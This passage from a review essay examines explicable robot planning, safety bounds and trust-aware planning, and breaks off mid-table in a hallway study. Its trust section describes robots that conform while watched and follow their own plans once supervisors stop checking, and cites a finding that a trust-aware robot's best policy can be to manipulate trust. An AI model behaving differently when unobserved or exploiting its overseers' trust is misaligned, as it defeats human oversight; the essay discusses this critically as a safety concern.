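Even a small task with 16 states and four actions in each has 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, policies. To reduce this number, Hanni and colleagues first remove an action from a state if taking it once, and acting optimally ever after, would already bring the return below the limit. With a full cup and δ = 0.90, this rules out using A straight away. The step never removes an acceptable policy, because no policy that includes such an action can meet the limit. It leaves some unacceptable policies because small losses add up, as when a robot twice gives up 8 points out of 100 and loses 16 in total.

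There may also be no single best policy. One policy can have the higher return in the person's model if the robot starts at the door, and another if it starts at the table. The full search therefore looks for the Pareto set, which contains every acceptable policy that no other acceptable policy beats. One policy beats another if its return is higher from at least one state and no lower from any other.

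The search begins with the robot's optimal policy and changes the action in one state at a time, always to an action that is no better for the robot. It abandons a branch as soon as a policy breaks the bound in any state. Hanni and colleagues prove that this finds the whole Pareto set. If a policy meets the bound but differs from the optimal one in several states, the robot can switch back to the optimal action in at least one of them without lowering its return from any state. If every such switch made the policy worse, the optimal policy would be worse too, which is impossible. Repeating the switch leads back to the optimal policy through policies that all meet the bound. The search follows this path in reverse, so it must reach the original policy.

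A faster, greedy search returns only one policy. It also starts from the robot's optimal policy, but it accepts a change if the new action is at least as good in the person's model and the policy still meets the bound. It stops when no change qualifies. Hanni and colleagues state that the result always belongs to the Pareto set, because otherwise some improvement would remain. This argument has a gap, since an improvement may require two changes at once. Suppose a robot chooses a route and then a shelf, with δ = 0.90:

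| Choice | Points in M^R | Points in M_h^R |
|---|---|---|
| Short route | 0 | 0 |
| Long route | −5 | 3 |
| Near shelf | 100 | 50 |
| Far shelf | 91 | 60 |

The search starts with the short route and the near shelf, which return 100 in M^R and 50 in M_h^R. If it considers the route first, it switches to the long one, which changes the returns to 95 and 53. It then rejects the far shelf, which would lower the robot's return to 86, below the bound. Going back to the short route would lower the return in the person's model, so the search stops at 53. The short route with the far shelf returns 91 and 60, which meets the bound and is better in the person's model. The policy the search found also meets the bound, so missing the better one can make the robot less explicable but not less safe.

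The difference in speed is large, as Hanni and colleagues found on a laptop:

| Task | δ | Full search | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff, 16 states | 0.95 | 2,816 policies, 1.7 minutes | 10 policies, 0.01 minutes |
| Cliff, 16 states | 0.85 | About 274,000 policies, 164 minutes | 19 policies, 0.01 minutes |
| Cave, 2,116 states in 15 groups | 0.90 | 729 policies, 42 minutes | 5 policies, 0.2 minutes |

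The cave was too large to search state by state, so the researchers grouped its states by hand and made the robot choose the same action in every state of a group. The guarantees hold only if the same action is right for all the states in a group.

### A cliff, a cave and a napkin

In the cliff task, the robot can travel along the edge without slipping, but the person thinks it might fall. The robot's best route follows the edge, while the person expects it to stay as far away as possible. The policies within the bound moved away from the edge, but not as far as the person expected. In the cave task, the robot has to collect two gold coins and avoid a monster. Its optimal policy collects both coins but stays close to the monster, while the person expects it to keep away and leave with one. With δ at 0.90, the robot collected both coins but took a longer path, farther from the monster.

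These simulations show sensible compromises, but they differ from the example of the box beside the cup. In the cliff and cave simulations, the expected behaviour is more careful than the robot's own, so the bound only stops the robot from wasting effort. The simulations do not test whether the bound prevents an accident that conforming to expectations would cause.

In a trial with a physical robot, a MOVO, which is a mobile robot with arms, brought a napkin to a person at a dining table. The person expected it beside the plate, but a vase of water stood in the way of the arm. The robot's optimal policy was to leave the napkin next to the vase, out of easy reach. With δ at 0.85, the robot drove round to the person's side and put the napkin beside the plate. With δ at 0.80, it moved the vase out of the way first.

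In both results, the robot puts the napkin where the person wanted it without reaching past the vase. The paper reports no human ratings, so we don't know whether people would find the second version more natural than the first. Lifting a vase full of water also has its own risk, which the robot's model may not describe well.

### Safety as a separate limit during learning

Safe Explicable Planning needs both models in advance. Hanni, Montaño and Zhang (2025), in *Safe Explicable Policy Search*, which they revised in May 2025, adapt the idea to a robot that is still learning. They also separate danger from poor performance. The robot maximises the explicability score under two conditions:

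- its average return for the task must stay above a required level
- its average safety cost must stay below a limit.

The safety cost counts harmful events separately from points. In the box example, the designer could assign a cost of 1 to each spill and allow an average cost of at most 0.01. Putting the box beside a full cup has an average cost of 0.05, so it exceeds the limit whether a handover earns 100 points or 1,000. The condition on the return stops the robot from neglecting its task in order to look normal.

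The method combines Gong and Zhang's explicability score with constrained policy optimization, an existing learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. Before each step, the algorithm uses recent experience to estimate how a change would affect the score and the constrained quantities. It then takes the step that appears to improve the score most while staying within the limits. If the policy already exceeds a limit, the algorithm first tries to bring it back. This is meant to reduce risk during training as well as afterwards, which matters for a robot that learns in a real kitchen. But the estimates come from a limited number of attempts, so the robot can still exceed a limit while it learns.

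The simulations used environments from Safety Gym, a standard collection of tasks for research on safe learning. In PointGoal, a simple robot must drive to a target while avoiding hazards. In PointButton, it must press the right button among several. The researchers also ran an experiment with a physical robot. They report that the method learned explicable behaviour that met the safety requirements and was still efficient.

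Other recent work improves parts of this approach without using M_h^R. PreSa (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) learns safe policies from human feedback on recorded behaviour, so the robot doesn't have to try anything dangerous to learn. It learns the policy directly, without first building separate models of reward and cost, and it did better than existing methods with both simulated and real feedback. However, it learns what people prefer, not what they expect of the robot. The algorithm in *SHAPO* (Mani and colleagues, 2026) gives rare unsafe actions more influence during training, so the robot is more cautious in situations it has seldom met. Explicable policy learning could use the same technique.

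### What the guarantees assume

The bound in Safe Explicable Planning is only as reliable as the robot's model, M^R, which the paper treats as the truth. Suppose the chance of a spill at A is really 5%, but M^R has it at 1%. The calculated return of using A then rises from 78 to 94, above the limit of 86.4. A also has the highest return in the person's model, so the robot puts the box there, beside the full cup. With the same error, a robot that ignored the person's expectations would still have chosen B, which has a return of 96. Because the explicable robot deliberately gives up some return, it has less room for mistakes in the model.

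A learning robot builds M^R from experience, which contains few examples of rare accidents. If putting a box down beside a full cup causes a spill 5% of the time, a robot that has done it 20 times still has about a one in three chance of never having seen a spill.

The bound also protects only against the person's mistakes. If the ground at the cliff really does crumble, the person is right to expect a wide detour and the robot's model is wrong. In the paper's example, the shortest route along the edge has a return of 94 and the widest detour has a return of 90, or 95.7% of the optimum. A designer who set a strict δ of 0.97 would rule out the widest detour, even though it would be the safest route.

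Hanni and colleagues leave the choice of δ to an expert, and suggest 90/94 as a starting point for the cliff because every fall returns far less than the detour. This works if there is a clear gap between the worst safe behaviour and the best unsafe one, and if the expert knows where it is. With the full cup, δ must be above 78/96, or 0.81, to exclude the risky placement, and no higher than 90/96, or 0.94, to allow the robot to move the cup. If the spill took off 200 points instead of 400, the lower limit would rise to 0.92. The expert therefore can't choose δ sensibly without deciding how many points to deduct for an electric shock.

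A separate safety cost avoids this exchange rate, but someone still has to decide which events to count and how many are acceptable, and the cost leaves out any hazard that nobody listed. The limit in Safe Explicable Policy Search applies to the average, so a policy can meet it by being harmless on most days and very dangerous on a few. A limit on the probability of a severe accident would suit many workplaces better. Hanni, Boateng and Zhang mention the variability of behaviour as a safety criterion for later work.

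These assumptions matter more for an explicable robot than for one that behaves strangely, because people have little reason to watch a robot closely when it does only what they expect.

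## Whether explicable plans earn trust

A supervisor who stops watching a robot takes a risk, because nobody will step in if the robot fails. Researchers commonly define trust as the willingness to take such risks. In *Trust-Aware Planning*, Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) borrow a definition from management research, in which trust is the intention to accept vulnerability because one expects the other party to behave well. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) notes that researchers who study robots have not settled on a single definition.

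A high rating for a plan is not trust in this sense, because people in the studies with block towers, the simulated car and the delivery robot scored how much sense the robot's actions made and lost nothing if the robot failed. A person can find a plan sensible and still be ready to stop the robot. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, also separate trust from perceived trustworthiness, which is a person's opinion of a partner's ability, benevolence (whether the partner cares about the person's interests) and integrity (whether it keeps to acceptable principles).

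Questionnaires record opinions, so researchers who want to observe trust itself have to give people something to lose. Rosenthal and Carter (2021) gave supervisors a task of their own and measured how willing they were to work on it while a robot acted alone. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) had people bet money on either the robot or a coin toss.

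### A robot that plans for trust

Zahedi and colleagues model a supervisor who oversees the same robot through a series of tasks and decides before each one whether to watch. The robot knows how much the supervisor trusts it, for instance from a short questionnaire. It can then follow its optimal plan, a perfectly explicable plan or a compromise. A plan also counts as explicable if the robot has explained it first, but the explanation adds to the plan's cost.

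The trust levels are the states of a Markov decision process, and the robot's choice of plan is the action. If the supervisor watches with probability ω at the current level, trust changes as follows:

- An explicable plan raises trust by one level, whether or not the supervisor watches.
- An unexpected plan that nobody watches also raises trust by one level, because the supervisor learns only that the robot reached the goal.
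- An unexpected plan that the supervisor watches leaves trust where it is or lowers it by one level. The stranger the plan, the more likely the drop.

The average cost of an unexpected plan π is

(1 − ω) · C(π) + ω · C_stopped,

where C_stopped is the cost of the plan up to the point where the supervisor stops the robot, plus a penalty for the unfinished task. Nobody stops an explicable plan, so its cost is the same either way.

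An invented example with two trust levels shows why a robot should follow the explicable plan early on and the optimal plan later. The supervisor watches 72% of the time when trust is low and 23% when it is high. The explicable plan costs 12. The optimal plan costs 6 if the supervisor isn't watching and 14 if the supervisor sees it, because the supervisor then always stops it. If trust was high, it also drops to low when the supervisor sees the optimal plan.

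At low trust, the optimal plan costs 0.28 × 6 + 0.72 × 14, or 11.76 on average, slightly less than the explicable plan. A robot that considered only the current round would therefore choose it. But the explicable plan guarantees that the next round starts at high trust, where the optimal plan costs only 7.84. The optimal plan gets the robot there just 28% of the time. Over many rounds, the policies compare as follows:

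| What the robot does | Rounds at high trust | Average cost per round |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the optimal plan | 55% | 9.6 |
| Conforms at low trust, follows the optimal plan at high trust | 81% | 8.6 |
| Always conforms | Almost all | 12.0 |

Zahedi and colleagues used four trust levels and varied the monitoring rates, the discount factor and the order of the tasks. The best policy was usually to conform at the two lower levels and follow the optimal plan at the two higher ones. They also tested a scenario with a Mars rover whose supervisor, an astronaut, does not know that it can carry several samples at once. The best policy there was to conform at every level except the highest. Starting from the lowest level, this policy had a total discounted cost of 179, compared with 416 for always conforming.

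Robots can also build trust without doing what people expect. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2019), a robot clearing a table earns trust by successfully removing three plastic bottles, which carry little risk, before it attempts a wine glass. A planner that ignored trust went for the glass first because it offered the highest reward, and people with little trust in the robot intervened unnecessarily. In the model of Zahedi and colleagues, success also builds trust, and a robot that nobody watches gains it just as fast with a strange plan as with an explicable one.

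### Watching the robot or labelling pictures

To test the model, Zahedi and colleagues recruited 79 people, nearly all of them students, to supervise a simulated robot for ten rounds. In each round, participants could either watch the robot move across a map and stop it at any step, or label pictures. They gained 100 points if the robot reached its goal and lost 200 if it failed. Labelling earned another 100, and stopping a robot that was doing something wrong earned 50. The points counted towards a cash bonus.

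Someone who labelled pictures would gain 200 points if the robot succeeded and lose 100 overall if it failed. Someone who watched the robot would gain 100 if it succeeded and 50 if it failed and they stopped it in time. Labelling was the better choice for anyone who thought the robot had more than a 60% chance of success, so the choice involved some vulnerability.

After each round, participants answered four questions about the robot, and their answers gave a trust score from 0 to 1. The score also determined the next task, because each quarter of the scale had its own map. One group had a robot that always conformed, another had one that always followed its optimal plan, and a third had one that chose between the two plans at random. The trust-aware robot conformed when the score was 0.5 or lower and followed its optimal plan when it was higher.

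| Robot | People recruited | People analysed | Trust after round 10 | Change since round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always explicable | 18 | 10 | Shown only in a graph | Increase (p = 0.001) |
| Trust-aware | 24 | 18 | 0.74 | Increase (p = 0.002) |
| Random | 20 | 11 | 0.546 | Not significant (p = 0.883) |
| Always optimal | 17 | 13 | 0.385 | Not significant (p = 0.849) |

Trust grew fastest with the robot that always conformed. This is the study's most direct evidence that explicable plans earn trust, but the paper reports no test comparing that robot with the one that never conformed.

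People's behaviour also fitted the model. Zahedi and colleagues estimated from the other three groups' data that participants watched 72% of the time at the lowest trust level, 64% and 52% at the next two, and 23% at the highest. However, each level had its own task, so differences between the maps could explain part of the decline.

### How far the study supports the model

Zahedi and colleagues excluded everyone who had watched the robot in three rounds or fewer, because these people had seen too little of its behaviour. But the study itself suggests that people watch a robot less when they trust it. Someone who trusted the explicable robot after two rounds, and then labelled pictures instead of watching it, would be missing from the results, even though a robot that earns trust should lead people to do this.

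The paper does not list how many people remained, but its statistics are enough to calculate the numbers. When a test compares the same people at two times, the group size is (t/d)², where t is the test statistic and d is the effect size. For the trust-aware robot, this gives (3.55/0.84)², or about 18. The sizes calculated for all four groups add up to 52 people and are consistent with the degrees of freedom in the other tests. The exclusions removed about 45% of the people with the explicable and random robots but only about a quarter of those with the other two, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups were comparable.

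The evidence for the trust-aware robot's lead is much stronger against the always-optimal robot (p = 0.0008) than against the random one (p = 0.032). The researchers used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. In the more usual two-tailed test, the p-value against the random robot would be about 0.06. When the researchers compared how much trust had grown since the first round, the difference between the trust-aware and always-optimal robots was not significant (p = 0.096) unless they removed a possible outlier.

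Zahedi and colleagues also found no significant difference in the growth of trust between the trust-aware and always-explicable robots (p = 0.149), and suggest that the more efficient trust-aware policy builds trust about as well. With groups of 18 and 10 people, the test could easily have missed a real difference. Trust grew by 1.59 standard deviations with the always-explicable robot and by 0.84 with the trust-aware one.

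The study's tasks and trust questions both favoured explicable plans. One of the four trust questions was about how well people could predict the robot's behaviour, which an explicable plan improves almost by definition. In three of the four tasks, the optimal plan was impossible on the participant's map. The robot that always followed the optimal plan must often have looked broken, so the study shows little about milder surprises, such as a route that is slightly too long.

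The claim that the trust-aware robot is more efficient depends on the last task:

| Task | Trust score | Cost of explicable plan | Cost of optimal plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 0.25 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 12 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 17 | 8 |
| 4 | Above 0.75 | 500 | 19 |

Over ten rounds, plan costs plus the minutes people spent watching averaged 3,170 for the always-explicable robot and 156 for the trust-aware one. Ten rounds of the first three tasks could cost at most 170, and watching could add only about 30, so the always-explicable robot must have done task 4, where its plan cost 500, about six times per person. It got this task because people trusted it, so earning more trust made it look less efficient. The 500 also depended on the researchers' choices, since they set costs of up to 245 for clearing or crossing rubble.

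The printed figures for this comparison are also inconsistent. The paper gives a standard deviation of 4,045 for the explicable robot's total cost. But no total could be much above 5,000, and with an average of 3,170, the standard deviation of ten totals can't exceed about 2,600. The printed averages and deviations give a t value of about 3.2, while the paper reports 9.63. A standard deviation of about 1,350 would give 9.63, so 4,045 is probably a misprint. The difference is significant with either t value, but its size still comes from task 4.

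### Surprises that turn out to be right

Trust ought to fall when a robot makes mistakes. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), 90% of participants were willing to give a robot another task after one failure, but only 63% after two. Violette and colleagues found that later successes restored a robot's perceived reliability without an apology. The case for explicable planning depends on a more specific claim, that people also lose trust in a robot that does the right thing in an unexpected way.

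Explicable plans do earn trust, at least for a while. In *Explanations and trust*, Lyons, Hamdan and Vo (2023) showed 148 people videos of a search-and-rescue robot that first followed its planned path and later left it. Trust fell after the deviation, as did ratings of the robot's ability, benevolence and integrity. The drop was smallest when the robot explained the deviation by describing what it had noticed around it.

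Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024), in *The Journey or the Destination*, tested a surprise much like those in explicable planning. In a virtual military mission, 82 participants followed a four-legged robot to a place where a helicopter would drop supplies. They had learned a route across a bridge, but during the mission the river had dried up and the robot turned off towards a faster crossing, at a point where participants could not see the river. The robot told half of them why and said nothing to the rest.

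People rated the robot as less trustworthy after it turned without explanation, but not after it explained the turn. Immediately afterwards, the two groups' ratings differed by 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. Participants then learned either that they had arrived two minutes early or that they had found quicksand and failed. Ratings were 1.6 points higher after the good outcome than after the bad one, and the outcome had the same effect whether or not the robot had explained itself. The explanations did not measurably increase workload.

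This suggests that a good result can repair much of the damage a single surprise does to trust, and that a one-sentence explanation can prevent that damage. However, the researchers had told participants to follow the plan strictly because it had been arranged with the pilot, so the robot broke an agreement as well as an expectation. The robot that explained its turn had also given spoken updates throughout, while the other never spoke. No group saw the robot keep to the bridge on the second mission, so the study can't show whether conforming would have earned more trust than explaining.

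An explanation may also take longer to work. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people fight fires in a computer game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot declined a request for help because it was evacuating someone else. Half the players read only "I'm busy", and the others also learned about the evacuation.

| Trust, from 1 to 10 | Before the refusal | Just after | End of game |
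|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Reason given | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

Giving the reason hardly softened the initial drop in trust, but trust then recovered almost completely. The benefit looks smaller on a longer questionnaire given before and after the game, where scores out of 100 fell by 6.4 points without the reason and 5.8 points with it. These two drops are nearly the same size, although Webb and colleagues emphasise that only the drop without the reason was statistically significant. A refused request is more personal than an odd route, so these figures probably overstate how much an unexpected plan would reduce trust.

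Some true explanations make people think worse of a partner. In the 2025 experiment by Kox and colleagues, 44 students followed a human or robotic partner through an area with hidden explosives, and one went off just ahead of them. The partner then said either that its sensor had missed the device or that it had chosen the fastest route because time was short. On a five-point scale, ratings of the partner's benevolence rose from 3.1 to 3.8 after the admission of error but fell from 3.2 to 2.7 after the explanation about speed. People reacted to robots and humans in much the same way. A robot that explains an optimal plan usually has to give the second kind of reason. This may do no harm when the plan only looks odd, but it could reduce trust when the plan saves the robot time by putting the person at risk.

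People may also learn to exploit a predictable robot over repeated encounters. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving-simulator study in which 30 people met each of three autonomous cars 20 times as it merged into their lane. Median trust was 5 out of 7 for the predictable car, 2 for a car that drove unpredictably so that people would give way, and 3 for a car that switched between the two styles. But drivers learned to exploit the predictable car and increasingly refused to let it in. The unpredictable car was also pushier, so the study doesn't show how much of the difference in trust came from unpredictability itself.

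Evidence on how trust affects supervision is mixed. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) supports the assumption that people rely more on a robot when they trust it, though they also rely on it more when the task is simple. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is harder to reconcile with the model. Sixty people supervised a robot arm that would have placed either 25% or 75% of its pieces correctly without help. People were more likely to make unnecessary corrections to the good robot and to withhold necessary ones from the poor robot, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The study varied competence, which is only one source of trust, but its result suggests that people may still intervene needlessly when a robot has a good record.

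### Trust that the robot does not deserve

An explicable plan shows that the robot did what the supervisor expected, which is weak evidence that its other plans are safe. In Zahedi and colleagues' model, the robot does what the supervisor expects while being watched closely, then switches to its own plans once the supervisor has mostly stopped watching. An error in the robot's map may first matter in a plan that the supervisor has never seen and is no longer checking. Kox and colleagues (2024) warn that too much trust can give a robot too much freedom and compromise safety.

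A robot that plans around trust may also learn to exploit it. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* compares two models of how trust affects people's behaviour and finds that, under one, the robot's best policy is to "manipulate" the person's trust.

Supervisors can protect themselves by continuing to check. *Computational Accounts of Trust in Human AI Interaction* (Zahedi, 2023), a dissertation that also warns against misplaced trust, treats monitoring as a game between supervisor and robot. In one delivery task, the robot can follow a safe plan of 29 steps or a probably risky one of 22. If the supervisor watches often enough, the robot does best to follow the safe plan, so constant monitoring is unnecessary. This works only if the supervisor keeps watching at that rate after trust has grown.

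Zahedi and colleagues respond to the danger of undeserved trust by noting that they assume the robot's model of the task is correct. If it is, full trust does no harm. If the robot is unsure of its model, they propose that it account for a small chance of failing while nobody is watching, which would bring a large penalty and a sharp loss of trust. A designer could also add some uncertainty on purpose, and the robot might then no longer benefit from full trust.

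In the example with two trust levels, suppose every plan has a 5% chance of failing. A failure costs 200 if nobody is watching, but a supervisor who is watching prevents it at no extra cost. Leaving aside the loss of trust after a failure, conforming only at low trust now costs 15.4 per round, while always following the optimal plan costs 15.1. The robot therefore stops trying to build trust, as the researchers intend, but the supervisor sees more plans that look wrong. The robot has no better way to limit trust in this model, because an explicable plan always raises it. A message that the map may be out of date would be more direct, but the model would need a rule for how such a warning lowers trust.

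The proposal also requires the robot to have a realistic estimate of how often it fails. If the true chance of failure is 5% but the robot estimates 0.1%, its best policy is again to conform until the supervisor trusts it and then follow its own plan, unwatched 77% of the time.

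## Whether explicable plans improve coordination

An explicable plan helps a team only if it changes how the person works. A supervisor who trusts a robot can leave it to work alone, but a teammate can't, because the teammate's next step depends on what the robot is about to do.

### Making sense, anticipating and saving time

A robot's plan may make sense to the people who see it, may let a teammate anticipate the robot's next step, and may help the team finish sooner or spend less time idle. Ratings and labels measure the first of these effects and prediction tests measure the second, but measuring the third requires timing the team's work. Most studies of explicable plans use only ratings and labels. The people who scored the simulated car and the delivery robot for Kulkarni and colleagues had no work of their own that depended on the robot.

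A plan can make sense without being easy to anticipate, as with the four equally short routes to bay A in the warehouse.

Even a correct guess saves time only if it lets the teammate start a task earlier and that task is holding up the team.

### A longer route that saves time

Suppose a robot is bringing a crate to a workshop with two doors, and a worker has to clear a space inside the door the robot will use. The worker expects it to use the front door. In this made-up example, the robot takes 50 seconds to reach the front door and 40 to reach the back door, and the two routes split after 20 seconds. The worker needs 50 seconds to clear the space.

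If the robot always uses the front door, the worker starts clearing at once. If it uses whichever door is quicker that day, the worker waits to see which way it turns. The crate can come in when both the robot and the space are ready, which happens at

max(r, w + h),

where r is the robot's driving time, w the time the worker waits before starting and h the time needed to clear the space. The table assumes that the back door is the quicker one today.

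| Situation | Robot that always uses the front door | Robot that uses the quicker door |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing takes 50 seconds | max(50, 0 + 50) = 50 | max(40, 20 + 50) = 70 |
| Clearing takes 10 seconds | max(50, 0 + 10) = 50 | max(40, 20 + 10) = 40 |
| Clearing takes 50 seconds, and the front route takes 80 | max(80, 0 + 50) = 80 | max(40, 20 + 50) = 70 |
| Clearing takes 50 seconds, but the worker always waits for the turn | max(50, 20 + 50) = 70 | max(40, 20 + 50) = 70 |

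In the first row, the robot drives for 10 seconds longer, but the team saves 20 seconds because nobody waits. When clearing takes only 10 seconds, the worker would be ready in time either way, so the longer route delays the team by 10 seconds. With these driving times, the two robots are equally good if clearing takes 30 seconds.

In the last row, the robot takes the expected route but the worker isn't sure enough of this to start early, so the team gains nothing. A new colleague might hesitate like this for the first few days.

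A message could achieve almost the same result as the longer route. If the robot announced that it would use the back door when it set off, and the worker needed 2 seconds to understand the message, the crate could come in after 52 seconds and the robot would still save 10 seconds of driving.

### Planning for the person's actions too

When the person only observes, the robot plans its own actions, and a surprise affects only the explicability score. *Interactive Plan Explicability in Human-Robot Teaming* adds the person's actions to the plan. The objective stays the same, but the robot's plan π and the expected plan π′ are both joint plans for the team.

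The robot can choose only its own part of the joint plan π and has to predict the rest, which makes the problem harder. A surprise can also make the original plan no longer apply. For example, a commander who sees the robot take a strange route may watch it more closely and give more orders.

The robot makes a new plan whenever the person departs from the predicted one. It also passes the list of all actions so far, including the person's, to the model that predicts labels. For example, turning back down a corridor looks odd on its own, but not if the commander has just asked for a room at the other end. The method assumes that the robot and the person never act at the same time.

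The researchers tested it on a simulated disaster site, where the commander chose which of four marked places the robot should visit next. As in the rescue mission, the commander didn't know which paths were blocked. People labelled 34 runs to train the model. On four new maps, 82.0% of the actions in the explicable plans made sense, compared with 67.2% in the plans from FF, the ordinary planner. When people could change their orders as they worked with a robot that used FF, the figure was 81.1%.

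These numbers are weak evidence even that the plans make sense. The two planners' scores were identical on two of the four maps, and weighting the maps equally shrinks the average gap from 14.8 percentage points to about 7. The researchers also counted every human action as explicable, so a plan can score higher just because the commander gives more orders.

The study did not measure whether explicable plans helped the teams work better. The researchers say that tests are still needed to find out whether such plans reduce replanning and the person's mental load.

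### Early actions that reveal the later ones

*Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* comes closer to testing coordination with task plans. Its authors, who worked at the University of California, Berkeley, considered robots that have to visit several places in any order. They call a plan t-predictable if a person who knows the goal and has seen the first t actions can work out the rest. The measure is the probability of the correct guess:

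P_t = P(aₜ₊₁, …, a_T | start, goal, a₁, …, aₜ).

To calculate how predictable a plan is, *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* assumes that people consider shorter ways of finishing exponentially more likely. Suppose a robot's optimal first stop leaves three reasonable ways to finish, with lengths of 8, 8.2 and 8.5. With β = 1, the shortest has a probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.2 + e^−0.5), or 0.41. If a different first stop leaves lengths of 8, 11 and 12, the shortest has a probability of 0.94, so the 1-predictable planner chooses that stop.

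The cost of getting to the first stop cancels out of the formula. The planner would choose the same first stop even if it were at the far end of the building, so a t-predictable plan can begin with an unexpected move. When t = 0, the person has seen nothing yet, and the most t-predictable plan is the optimal one.

In an online experiment, 200 people watched a robot visit zero, one or two of five or six targets and then predicted the order of the rest. The computed probabilities correlated strongly with their success rates (0.87). People predicted best when the planner had assumed the number of stops they actually saw, although after two stops the 2-predictable robot's advantage over the 1-predictable one was not significant. The researchers had chosen layouts where the theoretical gain was large, so the benefit in an ordinary room may be smaller.

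The 2-predictable robot's first two moves also confused and frustrated people. After seeing those moves, people could predict the rest well, but they didn't prefer this robot to the 1-predictable one. This shows that people can anticipate behaviour without finding it sensible.

The researchers then had 14 people work with a physical robot that switched off five power sources, shown as circles of light on the floor. Participants used a phone to steer a small toy robot, which had to jam the sensors at the third, fourth and fifth sources before the larger robot arrived. They succeeded significantly more often when the larger robot was 1-predictable than when it took the shortest route (p < 0.001), and 12 of the 14 preferred working with the 1-predictable robot. This was a fairer test than the online one because it included some layouts on which online participants had predicted the optimal robot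 better than the 1-predictable one.

These results support predictable plans but not explicable ones. Participants could see every target and distance, so their model of the robot was essentially the same as the robot's own. The shortest route was therefore already perfectly explicable by the usual definition, yet people coordinated worse with it. After seeing its first moves, some online participants compared the optimal robot to "a dysfunctional computer". People can't always work out the shortest route through five places, so a plan that is optimal in their model of the robot, M_h^R, may not be the plan they expect.

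The in-person task was designed to reward correct predictions. The researchers counted successful missions rather than measuring time, so a team that never failed but always took longer would have looked ideal. They also don't report how much further the 1-predictable robot had to drive.

### Making tea beside a robot arm

The best-known experiment on robot motion and teamwork measured time. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people prepare tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the person collected ingredients from bins of the same colour, so recognising the cup earlier let them start earlier.

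Each person worked with three kinds of motion. Functional motion only had to reach the cup without hitting anything, and it often twisted and turned on the way. Predictable motion took the efficient path, which makes it explicable in the planning sense. Legible motion swung out to one side early to show which cup the robot was reaching for. All three took the same amount of time. The comparison covers the third order, when two cups stood close together and the person didn't know which came next.

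People recognised the cup 33% sooner with legible than with predictable motion (p = 0.01), and much later with functional motion. They finished collecting the ingredients significantly sooner with predictable than with functional motion, but finishing times did not differ significantly between legible and predictable motion (p = 0.27). In videos, some people guessed the cup early but then slowed down to look back at the robot and check their guess.

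That null result is open to doubt. Fifteen of the 18 people finished sooner with legible motion, which would happen less than 1% of the time if the motion made no difference. The reported degrees of freedom suggest that the test treated the 54 trials as if 54 different people had done them, which makes small differences within each person hard to detect. Legible motion probably saved people some time, though less than their earlier start would suggest.

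The finishing time is also measured to the point when the last ingredient reaches the tray, not when the whole order is ready. Dragan and colleagues report that the robot took longer on its part than the people took on theirs. If so, a person who finished sooner may only have waited longer for the cup, like the worker who needs 10 seconds to clear a space.

The study's best evidence for explicable behaviour is that predictable motion outperformed functional motion, but the comparison favoured predictable motion because the researchers generated several functional paths for each reach and used the least legible. An optimal task plan may look odd, but it isn't chosen for being misleading.

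The study also raises a problem with measuring explicability by ratings. People tended to rate the legible motion as closer to what they had expected than the predictable motion, although the legible motion was less efficient. Their ratings of predictability and legibility were also highly correlated (0.91). In an online follow-up, 16 people thought about the motion they expected before watching videos, and they did not have to guess the cup. About 70% of their choices favoured the predictable motion. People who find a robot easy to work with may decide afterwards that it did what they expected. Good coordination could therefore lead a teammate to give a high explicability rating, even if explicability did not improve the coordination.

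### Clearer motion that takes longer

A later experiment with a robot arm shows that teammates can understand each other better and still be slower. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, studied shared steering of a robot arm by a person and a robot, a technique meant for people with motor impairments. The robot guesses which object the user wants and helps to reach it. If two objects are close together, its help looks the same for both, so the user can't tell whether the robot has guessed correctly and keeps steering.

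Fifteen people used a game controller to make a robot reach for one of two boxes 8 cm apart. When the robot's help was legible, it curved towards the box it guessed the person wanted, so that its path ruled out the other box.

| Measure | Standard help | Legible help |
|---|---|---|
| How intuitive the robot seemed, from 1 to 10 | 5.08 | 8.25 |
| Steering effort | 19.96 | 14.50 |
| Time per reach | 9.91 seconds | 11.13 seconds |

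Steering effort fell by 27%, but each reach took 12% longer. The users had no second task to start once they understood the robot, so nothing made up for the time the detour added. Liu and colleagues argue that people with motor impairments may care more about effort than about a second of delay. This is plausible, but they didn't say that any of their participants had such impairments.

Software teammates don't have these difficulties. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (Faria, Melo and Paiva, 2025) simulated a leader and a follower that had to meet at six food items in an order only the leader knew. Teams with a legible leader needed as many steps as teams with an optimal leader, or fewer. The follower was a program that inferred the leader's goal with Bayes' rule, so unlike the tea makers, it never looked back to check.

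### Passing a robot in a hallway

*Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) examines what people need to anticipate when a robot drives among them. In the study, 45 people walked back and forth along a hallway 2 metres wide, putting stickers on a board at each end, so that they repeatedly met a robot coming the other way.

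One version of the robot made its destination as clear as possible. In a hallway, the efficient path to the far end also reveals the destination best, so this motion was both predictable and legible. Three others signalled which side they would pass on, and the fifth only avoided collisions. The researchers measured how long before the closest point of each encounter it was clear that the robot and the person would pass comfortably, and what share of the avoiding the robot did.

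| What the robot signalled | Passing resolved before the closest point | Robot's share of the avoiding | Competence, from 1 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
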